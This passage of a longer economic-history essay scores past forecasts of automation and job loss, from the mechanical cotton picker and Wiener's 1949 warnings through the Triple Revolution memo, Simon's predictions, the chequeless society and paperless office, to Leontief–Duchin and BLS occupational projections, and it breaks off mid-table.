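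Hopkins did not forecast total employment, so we can score only a forecast inferred from his words. A reader who assumed the old pace would continue would have expected another 10% fall to take 27 years. At the average rate between 1936 and 1960, a 10% fall took about five years, which gives a timing ratio of about 0.2. On this reading, his error was proportionally as large as Berry's but in the opposite direction.

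Tractors already supplied 65% of farm power in 1940, and a forecaster then might have underestimated how much labour they had yet to save. Olmstead and Rhode's lowest estimate of the labour that tractors saved between 1944 and 1959 is slightly larger than the government's estimate for the whole period up to 1944. After the war tractors pulled or powered combines, balers and cotton pickers, and they spread in the South. In the region from Kentucky to Mississippi, they had supplied only about 31% of farm power in 1940. Total hours of farm work fell by nearly half between 1944 and 1959, and Olmstead and Rhode attribute 18% to 27% of that fall to the tractor itself.

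Hopkins knew that mechanization was "just getting under way in the South", and that was a better guide to the next twenty-five years than the average of the previous twenty-five. He could not have known that a war would draw people away from the countryside and then provide the money for the machines.

### Pushed out or drawn away

Hopkins had expected surplus workers to leave when better jobs appeared. Economists still disagree about whether cotton workers left for that reason or because machines replaced them. The answer affects how we judge the warnings of 1936. If workers had already gone to the cities for higher pay, the machines only did the work they had left behind, and the feared displacement hardly happened.

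In *The Cotton Harvester in Retrospect* (1986), Peterson and Kislev modeled the market for cotton pickers and attributed 79% of the decline in hand picking to rising wages outside farming and 21% to cheaper machine harvesting. Holley later used a similar method and put the split at 60% and 40%. People in the business often held a similar view. Jere Nash, who founded a farm machinery company in the Delta, said in 1977 that the picker "did not displace workers, but did replace them".

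Grove and Heinicke objected that if factories had drawn pickers away, growers would have had to pay more to keep the rest. But picking pay per 100 pounds fell by 31% after inflation between 1949 and 1964, which suggests that growers' need for pickers was shrinking faster than the supply. This evidence is strong but not conclusive, because yields rose by about four fifths over the same period. A picker in a heavier crop could fill more sacks in a day, so daily earnings may have fallen less than the rate per pound.

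They then estimated the causes of the decline in hand-picked cotton in twelve states, using fuller costs and the wages that unskilled migrants could expect. In their main estimate, cheaper machines explain 47% of the annual decline and outside wages only 4%. A federal scheme that paid growers to take land out of cotton also sharply cut demand for pickers while it ran.

The result depends on whether yields are assumed to affect growers' decisions as well as workers'. When they assumed, as the earlier studies had, that yields affected only workers' decisions, the machine's share dropped to 10% and that of outside wages rose to 26%. They prefer the version in which yields affect both, because growers plainly did respond to yields and because a simpler estimate that avoids the choice gives similar results. Their reasoning is good, but the estimates change so much with this assumption that neither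 47% nor 79% is a firm number.

The dates resolve part of the disagreement. The picker cannot have displaced the people who left the rural South during the war, because International Harvester had not yet sold one. In the West, growers mechanized until 1953 without dismissing pickers, because they used the machines on land newly planted with cotton. Heinicke and Grove date most of the displacement in the South to after 1959, when machine picking began to reduce the hand-picked crop on a large scale.

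The mass displacement that newspapers feared in 1936 came more than twenty years later, after many workers had already moved. Johnston's warning about tenants, which he made conditional on the machine's success, was correct. Berry's belief that displaced workers always end up better off is harder to check. Some did, but Mae Bertha Carter, a Mississippi farm worker, recalled the arrival of the pickers as "the time we was told to leave the farm". The federal government subsidized the research that made the machines profitable and rejected requests to help displaced farm workers retrain or move. Grove and Heinicke suggest that many displaced workers stayed nearby or drifted into small towns, which may help explain the poverty that persisted there. Their figures are totals for whole states, so they can't show how long those people took to find comparable work, or how many ever did.

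## The automation scare, 1949 to 1966

In August 1949, Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), warned Walter Reuther, the head of the American car workers' union, that machines would soon threaten his members' jobs. Wiener had recently published a book on cybernetics, his name for the study of control and communication in machines and animals. Wiener (1949), in *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*, explained that a large company had asked him whether to start making automatic control equipment. He refused to help because he expected the equipment to lead to "the factory without employees" and disastrous unemployment.

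Americans argued about automation from 1949 to 1966. The word usually meant machines that could sense and correct their own work without an operator. In *Confronting Automation*, the historian McGee describes an "automation panic" among the press and the public by the mid-1960s. The forecasts from this period are easier to score than those of the 1930s because several included a number of years.

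### Wiener's two forecasts

In the letter, Wiener guessed that unemployment would create a "critical situation" in "some ten to twenty years", and that a war might bring large-scale industrial unemployment "within two years". Wiener (1950), in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, applied the same range to the machines instead. He thought the new tools would take "ten to twenty years to come into their own", or less than five if the United States fought a major power such as Russia. The unemployment that followed would make the Depression of the 1930s "seem a pleasant joke".

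Wiener described an automatic factory in which photocells, thermometers and other instruments would send readings to a computer, which would compare them with instructions on a tape, move the tools and then check the result. He expected a computer good enough for factory control to cost a few thousand dollars once firms made them in moderate numbers. He thought the problem of giving machines senses was "already effectively solved". Preparing the tape was skilled work, but he considered it largely a one-time job whose cost would hardly matter.

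The first machines of this kind arrived on time. In 1952, MIT engineers demonstrated a milling machine that followed instructions on punched tape, and firms were selling such numerically controlled machine tools by the late 1950s. In 1961, General Motors began using the first industrial robot to lift hot metal castings out of a machine. That was eleven years after Wiener's book, so the timing ratio is between 0.6 and 1.1, depending on which end of his range we use.

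The machines then spread slowly. In the late 1970s only about 2% of American metal-cutting machine tools were numerically controlled, and the share reached roughly a tenth at the end of the 1980s. American factories had a few hundred robots in 1970 and a few thousand in 1980. If a tenth of all machine tools counts as widespread use, numerically controlled tools took almost forty years to reach it, and the timing ratio is between 2 and 4. Measuring by the number of machines somewhat exaggerates the delay, because one numerically controlled tool could often do the work of several ordinary ones.

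In Language Log's *AI panics*, the linguist Mark Liberman argued that Wiener had radically underestimated how long automation would take because he didn't see how hard it was to make machines recognize patterns, control complicated movements and combine the two. A reader objected that Wiener "wasn't that far off", since General Motors had a robot in 1961 and Fiat was advertising a car built by robots in 1979. Both judgements are reasonable, because the reader was describing the leading car plants rather than the whole problem Wiener thought engineers had nearly solved, which was Liberman's subject.

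The employment forecast did much worse. The official unemployment rates below include the peaks and low points of the period.

| Year | US unemployment rate |
|---|---|
| 1949 | 5.9% |
| 1953 | 2.9% |
| 1958 | 6.8% |
| 1961 | 6.7% |
| 1965 | 4.5% |
| 1969 | 3.5% |
| 1973 | 4.9% |
| 1975 | 8.5% |

Wiener's twenty years ended in 1969, when unemployment was at its lowest since 1953. The United States has never returned to the annual rates of the early 1930s, so the timing ratio for a slump of that size is more than 3.8, even if we allow him the full twenty years.

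The war version of the forecast is harder to judge because Wiener specified in his book a war against a major power with heavy demands for infantry, and the Korean War never required mobilization on that scale. The war began ten months after the letter, and the armed forces grew by about two million. Employers ran short of workers, and the mass unemployment forecast within two years did not occur. When the war ended, unemployment rose to only 5.5%.

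Time reported that Wiener repeated his warning at a management dinner in New York in about 1951. Luther Gulick, president of the Institute of Public Administration, estimated there that intelligent machines would replace some 7.5 million workers in ten years. If he meant that 7.5 million people would be left without work, he was wrong, since fewer than five million Americans were unemployed for any reason in 1961. If he meant that they would lose a particular job to a machine, his estimate may have been too low, because an American president later put such losses at about 1.8 million a year. An executive of Remington Rand, which was selling one of the first business computers, told the same audience that people accept new tools gradually and never suddenly. He had a commercial reason to be reassuring, but he was closer to the truth about speed.

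In the 1954 edition of his book, Wiener said he was less pessimistic than before because he had met managers who took the social dangers seriously, but he did not change his predicted dates.

### Congress asks about automation, 1955

Reuther took up the warning. In October 1955 a subcommittee of Congress held hearings on automation, recorded in the Joint Committee on the Economic Report's *Automation and Technological Change* (1955). In its own report, the subcommittee called them the first congressional recognition of automation as a trend. Time's *Automation* quotes Reuther's example of an engine-block line where 41 workers did a job that had once needed 117. He predicted that electronic controls would run "entire plants, offices or departments" and that mass unemployment would follow if the government did not plan for it.

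The engine-block line required 65% fewer workers, but it was only one operation. We can learn little from it about jobs in the whole car industry, which also depended on how many cars people bought and how many workers firms hired to maintain the new equipment. Reuther gave no date, and he warned of danger only if the government failed to act. Unemployment rose after 1955, to 6.8% in 1958, and stayed above 5% until 1964, so for several years the people who had worried about automation seemed to be right.

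### The Triple Revolution

In March 1964 a group including the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Robert Heilbroner and the car worker James Boggs sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum about three revolutions, in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. Gunnar Myrdal also signed, but said he agreed broadly rather than entirely. Their memorandum, Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), argued that cybernation would allow almost unlimited production with less and less labour. Because most people received their income through a job, they would then be unable to buy what the machines produced. The signers proposed giving every family an adequate income as a right, with large programmes of public works and education during the transition.

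They refused to give a timetable, saying that "no responsible observer" would try to describe the exact pace. But they made several claims about the near future that we can check.

"The Triple Revolution" (1964) predicted that productivity would grow faster from then on. It dated the start of the cybernation revolution to 1960, and output per hour had risen by more than 3.5% a year from 1961 to 1963, well above the historical average. But a recession began in 1960, and productivity usually grows quickly as an economy recovers, so that year is a misleading starting point. Productivity growth slowed in the late 1960s, and from 1973 to the end of the decade it was little more than 1% a year.

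They also expected "no significant job creation" by private employers in the coming years. Of 4.3 million new jobs from 1957 to 1962, they credited private industry's own efforts with only about 200,000. Ben Seligman, one of the signers, broke down job growth over a slightly longer period in *Automation and the State*, published in Commentary. Government accounted for 46% of the growth, government purchases for 19%, nonprofit institutions for 16% and part-time jobs created by private demand for 14%. That leaves about 5%, or some 215,000, for full-time jobs created by private demand. The 200,000 figure is so small because it excludes all part-time jobs and all jobs at private firms that were filling government orders. It was also a poor guide to later job growth, since private nonfarm payrolls grew from about 49 million in 1964 to about 58 million in 1969.

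"The Triple Revolution" (1964) said that Black unemployment could not be expected to "drop substantially". The rate for nonwhite workers, the category used in the statistics at the time, fell from nearly 10% in 1964 to a little over 6% in 1969, though it was still about double the white rate. It rose above 13% in the recession of 1975.

Their argument that the official figures missed people who had stopped looking for work holds up better. They estimated that over eight million people wanted jobs, twice the official number, and expected most of those who had given up never to return to the labour force. The share of all adults in the labour force rose during the boom, largely because more women took jobs, but men's participation kept falling. A low unemployment rate can hide some displacement in this way, although men were also retiring earlier and staying in school longer.

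### Simon expects the machines but not the unemployment

Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence who later won the Nobel prize in economics, was bolder than Wiener in his predictions about machines. He made at least three separate claims in a 1960 essay on whether machines would manage corporations. People often date these forecasts to 1965 because he reprinted the essay that year in his book *The Shape of Automation*. Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of old AI predictions for the Open Philanthropy Project, and Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, quote the essay at length.

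| What Simon expected | His limit | Timing ratio by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Computers with the problem-solving abilities of the brain | "within the next decade" | more than 4 |
| Machines "capable" of "any work that a man can do" | "within twenty years" | more than 3.3 |
| Machines able to take over every human function in organizations | "much less than twenty-five years" | more than 2.6 |

For the first row, Langlois wrote in 2002, forty-two years after the essay, that whether computers had yet duplicated the brain's abilities depended on what counted as duplicating. Simon thought replacing eyes, hands and legs would be much harder, yet he allowed only ten more years for it in his twenty-year limit for all human work.

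Simon had also predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. He told an interviewer in 1994 that this was his only failed prediction and that he had been off by a factor of four. A computer beat the champion in 1997, forty years after the forecast, which matched his estimate.

Simon did not expect mass unemployment, because he thought that comparative advantage would decide who did what. He gave the example of computers that are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers but only a hundred times faster than stenographers. A firm with limited computer time would save more labor by using it for bookkeeping and hiring people to take dictation. He expected people to keep jobs that involved rough physical surroundings, such as driving earth-moving equipment, or dealing with other people face to face.

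Simon's forecast that people would still have work corrects the impression that he expected them to become useless. Muehlhauser thinks this context also makes it less clear that Simon was predicting machines with human-level intelligence. But people can have a comparative advantage in some work even when machines are better at all of it, so the forecast about work does not make his forecast of what machines could do any less bold.

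Langlois finds that Simon's list of surviving jobs holds up remarkably well, and the growth of service work supports it. But Simon's reason for expecting people to have work was never tested in his lifetime, because no machine could do many of these jobs at all.

Simon dismissed pessimists, naming Heilbroner and Seligman, as "criers of alarm" in Dissent's *The Automation Bogy*, but he was himself far too optimistic about incomes. According to Technology Job Is No Excuse's *Automation Anxiety* (2013), he expected average family income to grow by 3% a year and reach $28,000, in 1966 dollars, after the turn of the century. Heilbroner, reviewing Simon's book, extended the projection to $224,000 by the mid-2060s and doubted that people could want so many goods. In 2000 the average was less than half of Simon's figure, so incomes never reached the level at which Heilbroner's objection would matter.

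### The commission's answer

The White House told the signers of *The Triple Revolution* in April 1964 that the president had already asked Congress for a commission on technological change. The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress had fourteen members, including Reuther, Thomas Watson of IBM, the economist Robert Solow and the sociologist Daniel Bell. Bell called the idea of a radical break with earlier technological change an "apocalyptic vision" in a letter to the New York Review of Books. The commission's report, *Technology and the American Economy*, appeared in February 1966. The members thought that technical change had sped up and might speed up further, but that no sharp break had occurred and none was likely "in the next decade".

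*Technology and the American Economy* (1966) measured the pace of technological change by output per hour worked. In the private economy, this grew by 2% a year in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War and by 3.2% a year from 1947 to 1965. Excluding farming, growth rose only from 2% to 2.5% a year. This growth fell far short of the huge increase in production that *The Triple Revolution* predicted.

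The commission explained unemployment much as the Works Progress Administration's researchers had in the 1930s, by comparing the growth of output with the growth of productivity and the labour force. Between 1953 and 1960 output grew by 2.4% a year, and the commission calculated that another 0.4 percentage points a year would have kept unemployment from rising. Over seven years that shortfall adds up to nearly three percentage points, about as much as unemployment rose. After 1960 output grew by more than 4.5% a year, and unemployment fell from 5.6% to 4.1% by the end of 1965.

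The boom also tested the Triple Revolution's claim that machines were gaining skills faster than many people could. If that had been the main cause of unemployment, extra spending should have mainly helped educated workers. Instead, in 1965 the unemployment rate for workers with eight years of schooling or less fell from 7.6% to 5.9%, while the rate for college graduates barely moved, from 1.5% to 1.4%. The commission compared the labour market to a queue in which employers hire from the front and move further back only when they need more people. One year is a short test, and the war in Vietnam was beginning to add to demand, but much of the fall in unemployment came before the large military build-up.

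Reuther, two other union leaders and two more members signed the report but added that it lacked a "tone of urgency". They agreed that the problems of the next decade were economically solvable and thought the obstacles were political. This was much less alarming than the crisis Wiener had described to Reuther in 1949.

### Lynn's shrinking lags

The commission also published a study by Frank Lynn of how long twenty major innovations took to go from basic discovery to the market. He divided that time into two parts. The first ended when someone recognized the discovery's commercial potential, and the second ended when a product or process was on the market.

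| Period | Discovery to recognition | Recognition to market | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1885–1919 | 30 years | 7 years | 37 years |
| 1920–1944 | 16 years | 8 years | 24 years |
| 1945–1964 | 9 years | 5 years | 14 years |

The first total is close to the 38 years that Ogburn's team had found between a working model and commercial success for inventions of 1888 to 1913. Almost all of the later shortening came in the first stage. Once a firm had decided to develop something, the work took five to eight years in every period.

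The speed-up may be smaller than it looks. Lynn had only twenty cases, about seven for each of the three periods, and found that consumer innovations took 20 years on average and industrial ones 34. A few more consumer products in the last group would shorten its average even if neither kind of innovation had become faster. If Lynn sorted the cases by date of discovery, the last group would also be missing slow innovations, because a discovery made in 1950 that took 25 years to reach the market could not have appeared in a study published in 1966.

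Another study for the commission, by the economist Edwin Mansfield, followed twelve innovations in four industries and found only a slight and unclear tendency for recent ones to spread faster. The average gap between invention and first use was about 14 years, and it then took between one and fifteen years for half of the firms in an industry to adopt an innovation.

The commission used these lags to forecast that any discovery that would matter much to the economy by 1975 was probably already in commercial development. This was about right. The shipping container and the integrated circuit, which both had large effects by 1975, were in commercial use in 1966. The microprocessor went on sale in 1971, but its main economic effects came after 1975.

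### Jobs in 1975

The commission asked the Bureau of Labor Statistics to project employment in 1975. The bureau extended existing trends, allowed for new technology it could identify, and assumed the government would keep unemployment at 3%. The last column comes from the bureau's later payroll counts. All figures are in millions.

| Employment outside farming | 1964 | Projected for 1975 | Actual in 1975 |
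|---|---|---|---|
| All employees | 58.2 | 75.9 | 76.9 |
| Manufacturing | 17.3 | 19.7 | 18.3 |
| Construction | 3.1 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Services and miscellaneous | 8.6 | 12.3 | 13.9 |
| State and local government | 7.2 | 12.2 | 11.9 |

The bureau's projected total was off by just over 1% after eleven years, even though the country was in a severe recession in 1975. The bureau expected too many jobs in factories and construction and too few in services. The Triple Revolution's forecast for private employers was too low by more than ten million jobs.

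Unemployment, however, was 8.5% instead of the assumed 3%. The number of jobs was about right, so the error came mostly from underestimating the labour force. The bureau's figures imply about 91 million people, compared with an actual 94 million or so, though the comparison is rough because the definitions changed. The 3% was also a condition rather than a prediction, since the commission had said that rising unemployment would be "the fault of public policy". That makes its view of unemployment hard to refute, because it could blame any bad result on the government.

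Nobody in the debate predicted that productivity growth would fall by more than half after 1973. Optimists and pessimists argued over whether it would stay near 3% or speed up. The commission was right that an upward break was unlikely by 1975, but it also thought productivity growth might increase in the decade ahead.

### Brozen scores the alarms

University of Chicago economist Yale Brozen treated the warnings of 1949 and 1955 as failed forecasts in a 1965 lecture, reprinted by Chicago Booth as *Don’t Fear Automation…Fear the Minimum Wage*. He noted that the number of Americans with civilian jobs had grown from 59 million in 1949 to 63 million in 1955 and 71 million in 1965. Factory workers' hourly pay had risen 44%, from $1.80 to $2.60 in 1965 dollars.

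Brozen (1966) wrote in *Automation* that Wiener had predicted "a decade or more of ruin and despair" and that this had been postponed for at least 17 years. Wiener's letter to Reuther does not contain that phrase. It put the crisis ten to twenty years ahead, between 1959 and 1969, so the forecast still had three years to run in 1966. Brozen was right about the outcome, but he made the forecast look more overdue than it was. Unemployment is a better test than job totals, which tend to rise with population, and it also supports him, falling from 5.9% in 1949 to 4.5% in 1965.

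Brozen and the commission agreed that automation did not cause general unemployment but disagreed about why unskilled people had trouble finding work. Brozen blamed the minimum wage, which rose from 29% of average factory pay in 1949 to 51% in 1963, while the commission blamed weak demand. Over the next few years, the minimum wage stayed near half of factory pay and teenage unemployment fell from about 16% in 1964 to about 12% in 1969. This suggests that demand mattered a good deal, but it does not rule out an effect from the minimum wage.

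### Failures of technology and failures of economics

Simon's main errors and Wiener's first one were about technology. The Triple Revolution was wrong mainly about economics, because it mistook a few years of slack demand for a permanent change in how the economy worked. The commission and Brozen made neither mistake about jobs, though the commission projected employment well and unemployment poorly.

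Wiener's unemployment forecast is harder to classify because the machines he expected to cause the crisis had hardly spread by 1969. The absence of a crisis is therefore weak evidence of what would have happened if they had. Farming is a better test because machines spread quickly there. Wiener had thought farm workers were partly protected because they covered a lot of ground and handled varied crops. But the commission reported that farm productivity grew by 5.7% a year after the war while farm output grew by only 1.4%, and the number of farmers and farm workers fell from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964. This 42% fall did not cause mass unemployment, but the commission found that too many of those who left had only "exchanged rural poverty for an urban ghetto".

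Wiener and Simon also disagreed about what would happen to workers who competed with machines, and the period could not settle the question. Wiener called the automatic machine the economic equivalent of slave labour, and argued that anyone competing with it would have to accept the same conditions. Simon's argument implies that people will have some useful work as long as machine time is scarce, but not that the work will pay well. If machines that could do a job became very cheap, people could still find work but earn no more than the machines cost to run. Factory pay rose by 44% between 1949 and 1965 because most factory workers did not yet compete with such machines.

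## Computers in the office, 1958 to 2010

American firms began using computers for office records in the mid-1950s, when public debate about automation was mostly about factories. Some experts predicted that computers would displace large numbers of clerks. According to *Technological change and employment* (1987), clerical employment instead kept rising for the next three decades. *Automation of America's Offices, 1985-2000* (1985), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, puts the number of clerical jobs at 6.6 million in 1950 and 16.9 million in 1980, a rise from 11% to 17% of all employment.

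Those first warnings rarely had a date. Later forecasts about the office were more specific, and we can check four of them against counts of managers, cheques, paper and clerks.

### Middle managers

In November 1958 the management scholars Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler published *Management in the 1980's* in the Harvard Business Review. They wrote about "information technology", by which they meant computers, mathematical methods of making decisions, and programs that might one day imitate higher-order thinking. Middle managers then spent much of their time gathering information for the people above them and turning plans into instructions for the people below. Leavitt and Whisler expected computers to take over a lot of this work, letting a small group at the top take back decisions it had delegated. They predicted that far fewer middle managers would remain, and that most of them would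 do routine work.

Other experts went further and predicted that middle management would disappear by 1980, as Drucker recalls in *From Middle Management to Knowledge Organization*. He thought few predictions had been "disproven so fast and so completely", because a boom in middle management began just as they appeared and lasted twenty years.

Official counts mostly support Drucker. The United States had about 7 million managers and proprietors in 1960 and nearly 11 million in 1980, a slightly larger share of a growing workforce. *Evaluating the BLS 1988–2000 employment projections* (Alpert and Auyer, 2003) reports 12.3 million executives, administrators and managers in 1988 and 15.0 million in 2000, which was 10.4% of all jobs in both years. These counts include top executives, and the earlier ones include shopkeepers, so they can't show exactly what happened to middle managers.

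Technology Decisions' *Management in the 2040s* calls the 1958 article "remarkably prescient". This praise has some basis, because some firms did use computers to remove layers of management. The Office of Technology Assessment reported in 1985 that some corporations had bought office systems for that purpose, but it also reported a strong job market for managers, because firms had cut too many in the preceding recession.

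A note in Myers, *The Impact of Computers on Management*, lists Leavitt and Whisler's article among predictions that projected the rapid progress of the 1950s into the 1980s. They also assumed that firms would use roughly the same amount of information. When computers made information cheaper, firms collected more of it, and someone had to read it and act on it. The Office of Technology Assessment found that information-heavy industries such as insurance and securities had relatively many managers, and that some decisions took longer because there was more to consider.

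### The chequeless society

Consultants and researchers in the United States began discussing a "checkless society" in 1954, according to *Will we ever have a cash free society?* by Batíz Lazo, Haigh and Stearns. They reasoned that once the big banks had put their accounts on computers, it would be fairly simple to connect the computers and send payments as messages. They expected the new system to be better for everyone, because paper cheques were slow, expensive to handle and easy to forge.

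In the 1960s and 1970s American banks came to treat the move from paper to electronic payments as rapid and inevitable. Hunt and Hunt (1986), in *Clerical Employment and Technological Change*, recall that many experts had expected electronic transfers to replace paper transactions by the early 1980s. Bátiz-Lazo, Haigh and Stearns, in *How the Future Shaped the Past*, argue that such shared expectations matter in themselves because whole industries plan their investments around them. The forecast may therefore have brought electronic payment closer, even though its date was wrong.

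Estimates from the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, show how far off this was:

| Year | Cheques, in billions |
|---|---|
| 1979 | 33 |
| 1995 | 50 |
| 2000 | 42 |
| 2009 | 25 |
| 2021 | 11 |

Americans wrote about 50% more cheques in 1995 than in 1979, and the number did not fall back to its 1979 level until the mid-2000s.

Computers were partly responsible for the rise in cheque use. In the 1950s, banks had agreed to print account numbers in magnetic ink so that machines could sort cheques, which let them handle far more cheques at a low cost. Replacing cheques with electronic payments also took more than connecting the banks' computers. A shop needed a terminal, its bank and the customer's bank had to join the same network, and the customer had to want to change. Many customers paid little or nothing for cheques and liked the few days' delay before the money left their accounts.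 Debit cards overcame most of these obstacles, but they did not become common in American shops until the 1990s.

### The paperless office

Infostory's *The Paperless Office of the Future, Still* (2011) reprints several predictions of the decline of office paper. In January 1970 the trade magazine Administrative Management published a prediction that electronic devices would largely replace paper memos, letters and forms by the end of the decade. In June 1975 Vincent Giuliano of the consulting firm Arthur D. Little told BusinessWeek that business use of paper for records and correspondence should be declining by 1980. He expected most record-handling to be electronic by 1990.

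George Pake, the head of Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, appeared in the same BusinessWeek feature and became the best-known of the forecasters. Business Insider's *40 Years Ago, This Is What People Thought The Office Of The Future Would Look Like* quotes him as expecting that in 1995 he would have a screen and keyboard on his desk and use them to call up documents and receive his mail. Many office workers had that equipment by 1995, so this forecast was about right. He made no firm forecast about paper, saying only that he did not know how much printed copy he would want, although The Conversation's *Still not paperless after all these years* says he thought the paperless office was inevitable.

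Paper use rose instead. In *The paperless office* (1987), Calvert wrote for the business equipment industry that "we are consuming more paper than ever before". American Heritage's *The Myth of the Paperless Office* (2025) describes the same increase, even as one technology after another was supposed to end it. American use of printing and writing paper peaked around 2000. First-class mail, which carried most business letters and bills, peaked in 2001 at about 104 billion items and had fallen by a quarter by 2010. The decline Giuliano predicted therefore began about twenty years late.

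In 1980 most offices did not have the equipment that was supposed to replace paper. Hunt and Hunt cite a 1983 survey of 1,264 secretaries in large establishments that handled a lot of information. Fewer than a quarter had an electronic typewriter with a memory, a word processor or a personal computer at their own desks, and almost none had direct access to electronic mail. Systems from different makers often could not exchange messages, so paper was the one format that every office could read. When the equipment arrived, typists who had once avoided retyping a whole letter could print a clean copy after every small change.

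### Leontief and Duchin's model

Wassily Leontief had won the Nobel prize in economics for input-output analysis, a way of tracing how each industry depends on the others. In 1982 he published an essay on automation and jobs, according to Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016). In 1984 he and Faye Duchin, a colleague at New York University, completed a study of how computers would change the need for labour in the United States up to 2000.

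An input-output model starts from a table, *A*, of what each industry buys from every other industry to make a dollar's worth of its own product. The output of each industry, *x*, must cover both *Ax*, the output that industries use up in supplying each other, and *y*, the goods that households, governments and investors want, so *x* = *Ax* + *y*. Solving this equation gives the output that each industry must produce. A second table, *L*, lists the workers in each occupation that an industry needs for a dollar of output, so *Lx* gives the number of secretaries, managers or machinists the whole economy needs.

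Leontief and Duchin also included tables for the equipment that industries buy to expand and to replace old machines, so faster growth in the model led to more investment. They represented automation by changing the numbers in the tables. For example, a bank with word processors needed more computers and fewer typists for the same output.

The study compared four scenarios. The first assumed no new technology after 1980. The second and third assumed that computers would spread, faster in the third. All three used the Bureau of Labor Statistics' forecast of demand and required more workers than the country would have. The fourth therefore kept the third's mix of goods but reduced the total to what the available workers could produce. To make the same goods, the third scenario needed about 11 million fewer workers than the first in 1990 and 20 million fewer in 2000.

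Leontief and Duchin concluded that automation would not cause dramatic unemployment by 2000 if the economy managed a smooth transition. The large projected effects were on particular occupations. The table gives the fourth scenario's results, from data that Duchin supplied to Hunt and Hunt.

| Occupation | Workers in 1982, millions | Projected for 1995, millions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All occupations | 107.3 | 143.8 | +34% |
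| Managers | 11.2 | 12.5 | +11% |
| All clerical workers | 18.0 | 17.8 | −1% |
| Secretaries | 5.0 | 4.6 | −7% |
| Office machine operators | 0.8 | 0.2 | −72% |
| Farmers and farm workers | 3.3 | 4.8 | +46% |

The farm figure is a product of the method. Leontief and Duchin wanted to isolate the effect of computers, so they allowed no other technical progress. Because computers did little for farm work, feeding a larger population required many more farmers in the projections. Nobody expected this increase to happen, and Hunt and Hunt objected that it made the projections misleading for policy.

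Leontief and Duchin assumed that 70% of typists would have word processors by 1990 and that the machines would save 80% of typing time. Together, these assumptions cut the number of typists needed for a given output by 56%. Secretaries spent 39% of their hours typing, because about 24% of them typed full time and the rest typed for a fifth of their time. The saving for secretaries was therefore about 22% of their hours.

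Leontief and Duchin based the 80% on a 1978 article in Administrative Management, the magazine that had expected paper memos to disappear in the 1970s. Other studies they cited found savings of 20% to 50%. A saving of 20% would have reduced the need for typists by only 14% and for secretaries by about 5%. Leontief and Duchin also assumed that word processors would create no lasting new work, and that the machines would save as much labour in a one-secretary office as in a large insurance company. Hunt and Hunt thought the first assumption "untenable" because the machines were ideal for redrafts, form letters and updated reports. They objected to the second because a firm with one secretary would keep that secretary.

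Clerical employment rose 16% between 1988 and 2000, from 22.1 million administrative support workers to 25.6 million, according to Alpert and Auyer's figures. Their category differs from Leontief and Duchin's, mainly because it leaves out cashiers, so the growth rates are more comparable than the totals. Clerical jobs grew by about 1.2% a year, while Leontief and Duchin had projected a slight decline. Managers' jobs grew by about 1.7% a year, twice as fast as they had projected.

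They were more accurate about secretaries, though they underestimated the decline. The government's household survey counted about 3.9 million secretaries in 1983 and 3.4 million in 1995. The forecasters were also roughly right about how fast computers would spread, since well over half of American clerical workers used one at work by 1989. Their main error was underestimating how much clerical work there would be. Firms that needed fewer typists hired other clerks to handle orders, claims and customers' questions.

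### The Bureau's own projections

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected the number of jobs in 1975 to within just over 1%, as the automation commission's figures showed. It has since made regular projections by occupation and compared them with what happened. The Bureau projects employment in each industry and then applies a staffing pattern, which is the share of the industry's workers in each occupation. Computers mainly affect the staffing pattern.

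Alpert and Auyer checked the Bureau's 1988 projections for 2000. The Bureau expected employment to grow by 15%, but it grew by 22%, so the projection was 7.6 million jobs, or 5.3%, too low. The projections for six of the nine broad occupational groups were off by less than 10%. The Bureau's figure for clerical workers was 3.4% too low, and its figure for managers was only 11,000 too high out of 15 million.

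A forecast of no change after 1988 would have been 14% too low for clerical workers and 18% too low for managers, so the Bureau did much better for both groups. For factory operators and labourers, a no-change forecast would have been 12% too low, and the Bureau's was 11% too low. Alpert and Auyer attribute the error in that group's share of new jobs mainly to the Bureau overestimating the effects of automation.

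The Bureau predicted the right direction for eight of the nine groups. All nine grew, so guessing growth for every group would have been right for all nine. Direction is a harder test for occupations exposed to computers, because some of them shrank.

| Occupation | Jobs in 1988 | Projected change by 2000 | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| General office clerks | 2,519,000 | +18% | +27% |
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | 2,252,000 | +1% | −6% |
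| Computer programmers | 519,000 | +48% | +41% |
| Data entry keyers | 452,000 | −6% | +4% |
| Systems analysts | 403,000 | +53% | +62% |
| File clerks | 263,000 | +10% | +10% |
| Payroll and timekeeping clerks | 176,000 | −2% | +2% |
| Directory assistance operators | 33,000 | −21% | −20% |

The Bureau got the direction wrong for three of these eight occupations. It expected the number of bookkeepers to hold steady just as software was taking over their work. It also expected data entry to shrink, as did the Office of Technology Assessment, which in 1985 had named data entry as the work that technology might most dramatically replace, though perhaps not within a decade. The Bureau's perfect figure for file clerks was partly luck, because its errors about industry size and staffing patterns cancelled out. If it had known the true figures for only one of the two, it would have been off by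 11% or 12%.

Other reviews found similar results. Veneri (1997) judged the projections for 1995 too conservative, although the Bureau got the direction right for all nine groups and was more than 10% off for only one. Rosenthal (1999), in *The quality of BLS projections*, found that the Bureau projected broad trends fairly accurately but did not become more accurate over time, despite repeated changes of method. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Projections Evaluation* reports that the direction was right for 77% of occupational groups for 2012 to 2022.

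Even cautious projections can contain errors that mislead the people who rely on them. *How accurate are recent BLS occupational projections?*, by Bishop and Carter, describes analysts of the early 1980s who used the Bureau's figures to argue that low-skilled jobs would grow relative to high-skilled ones. The Bureau's projections for 2000 underestimated the number of professional workers by 2.3 million, including about a million in computer-related jobs.

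We can compare several of these forecasters directly on bank tellers. Hunt and Hunt also reviewed a 1984 study by David Roessner of the Georgia Institute of Technology, who asked a team of researchers and industry experts how much clerical time computers would save in banking and insurance. The Roessner figures below are calculated from his totals for banking.

| Forecast | Tellers at the start | Tellers forecast |
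|---|---|---|
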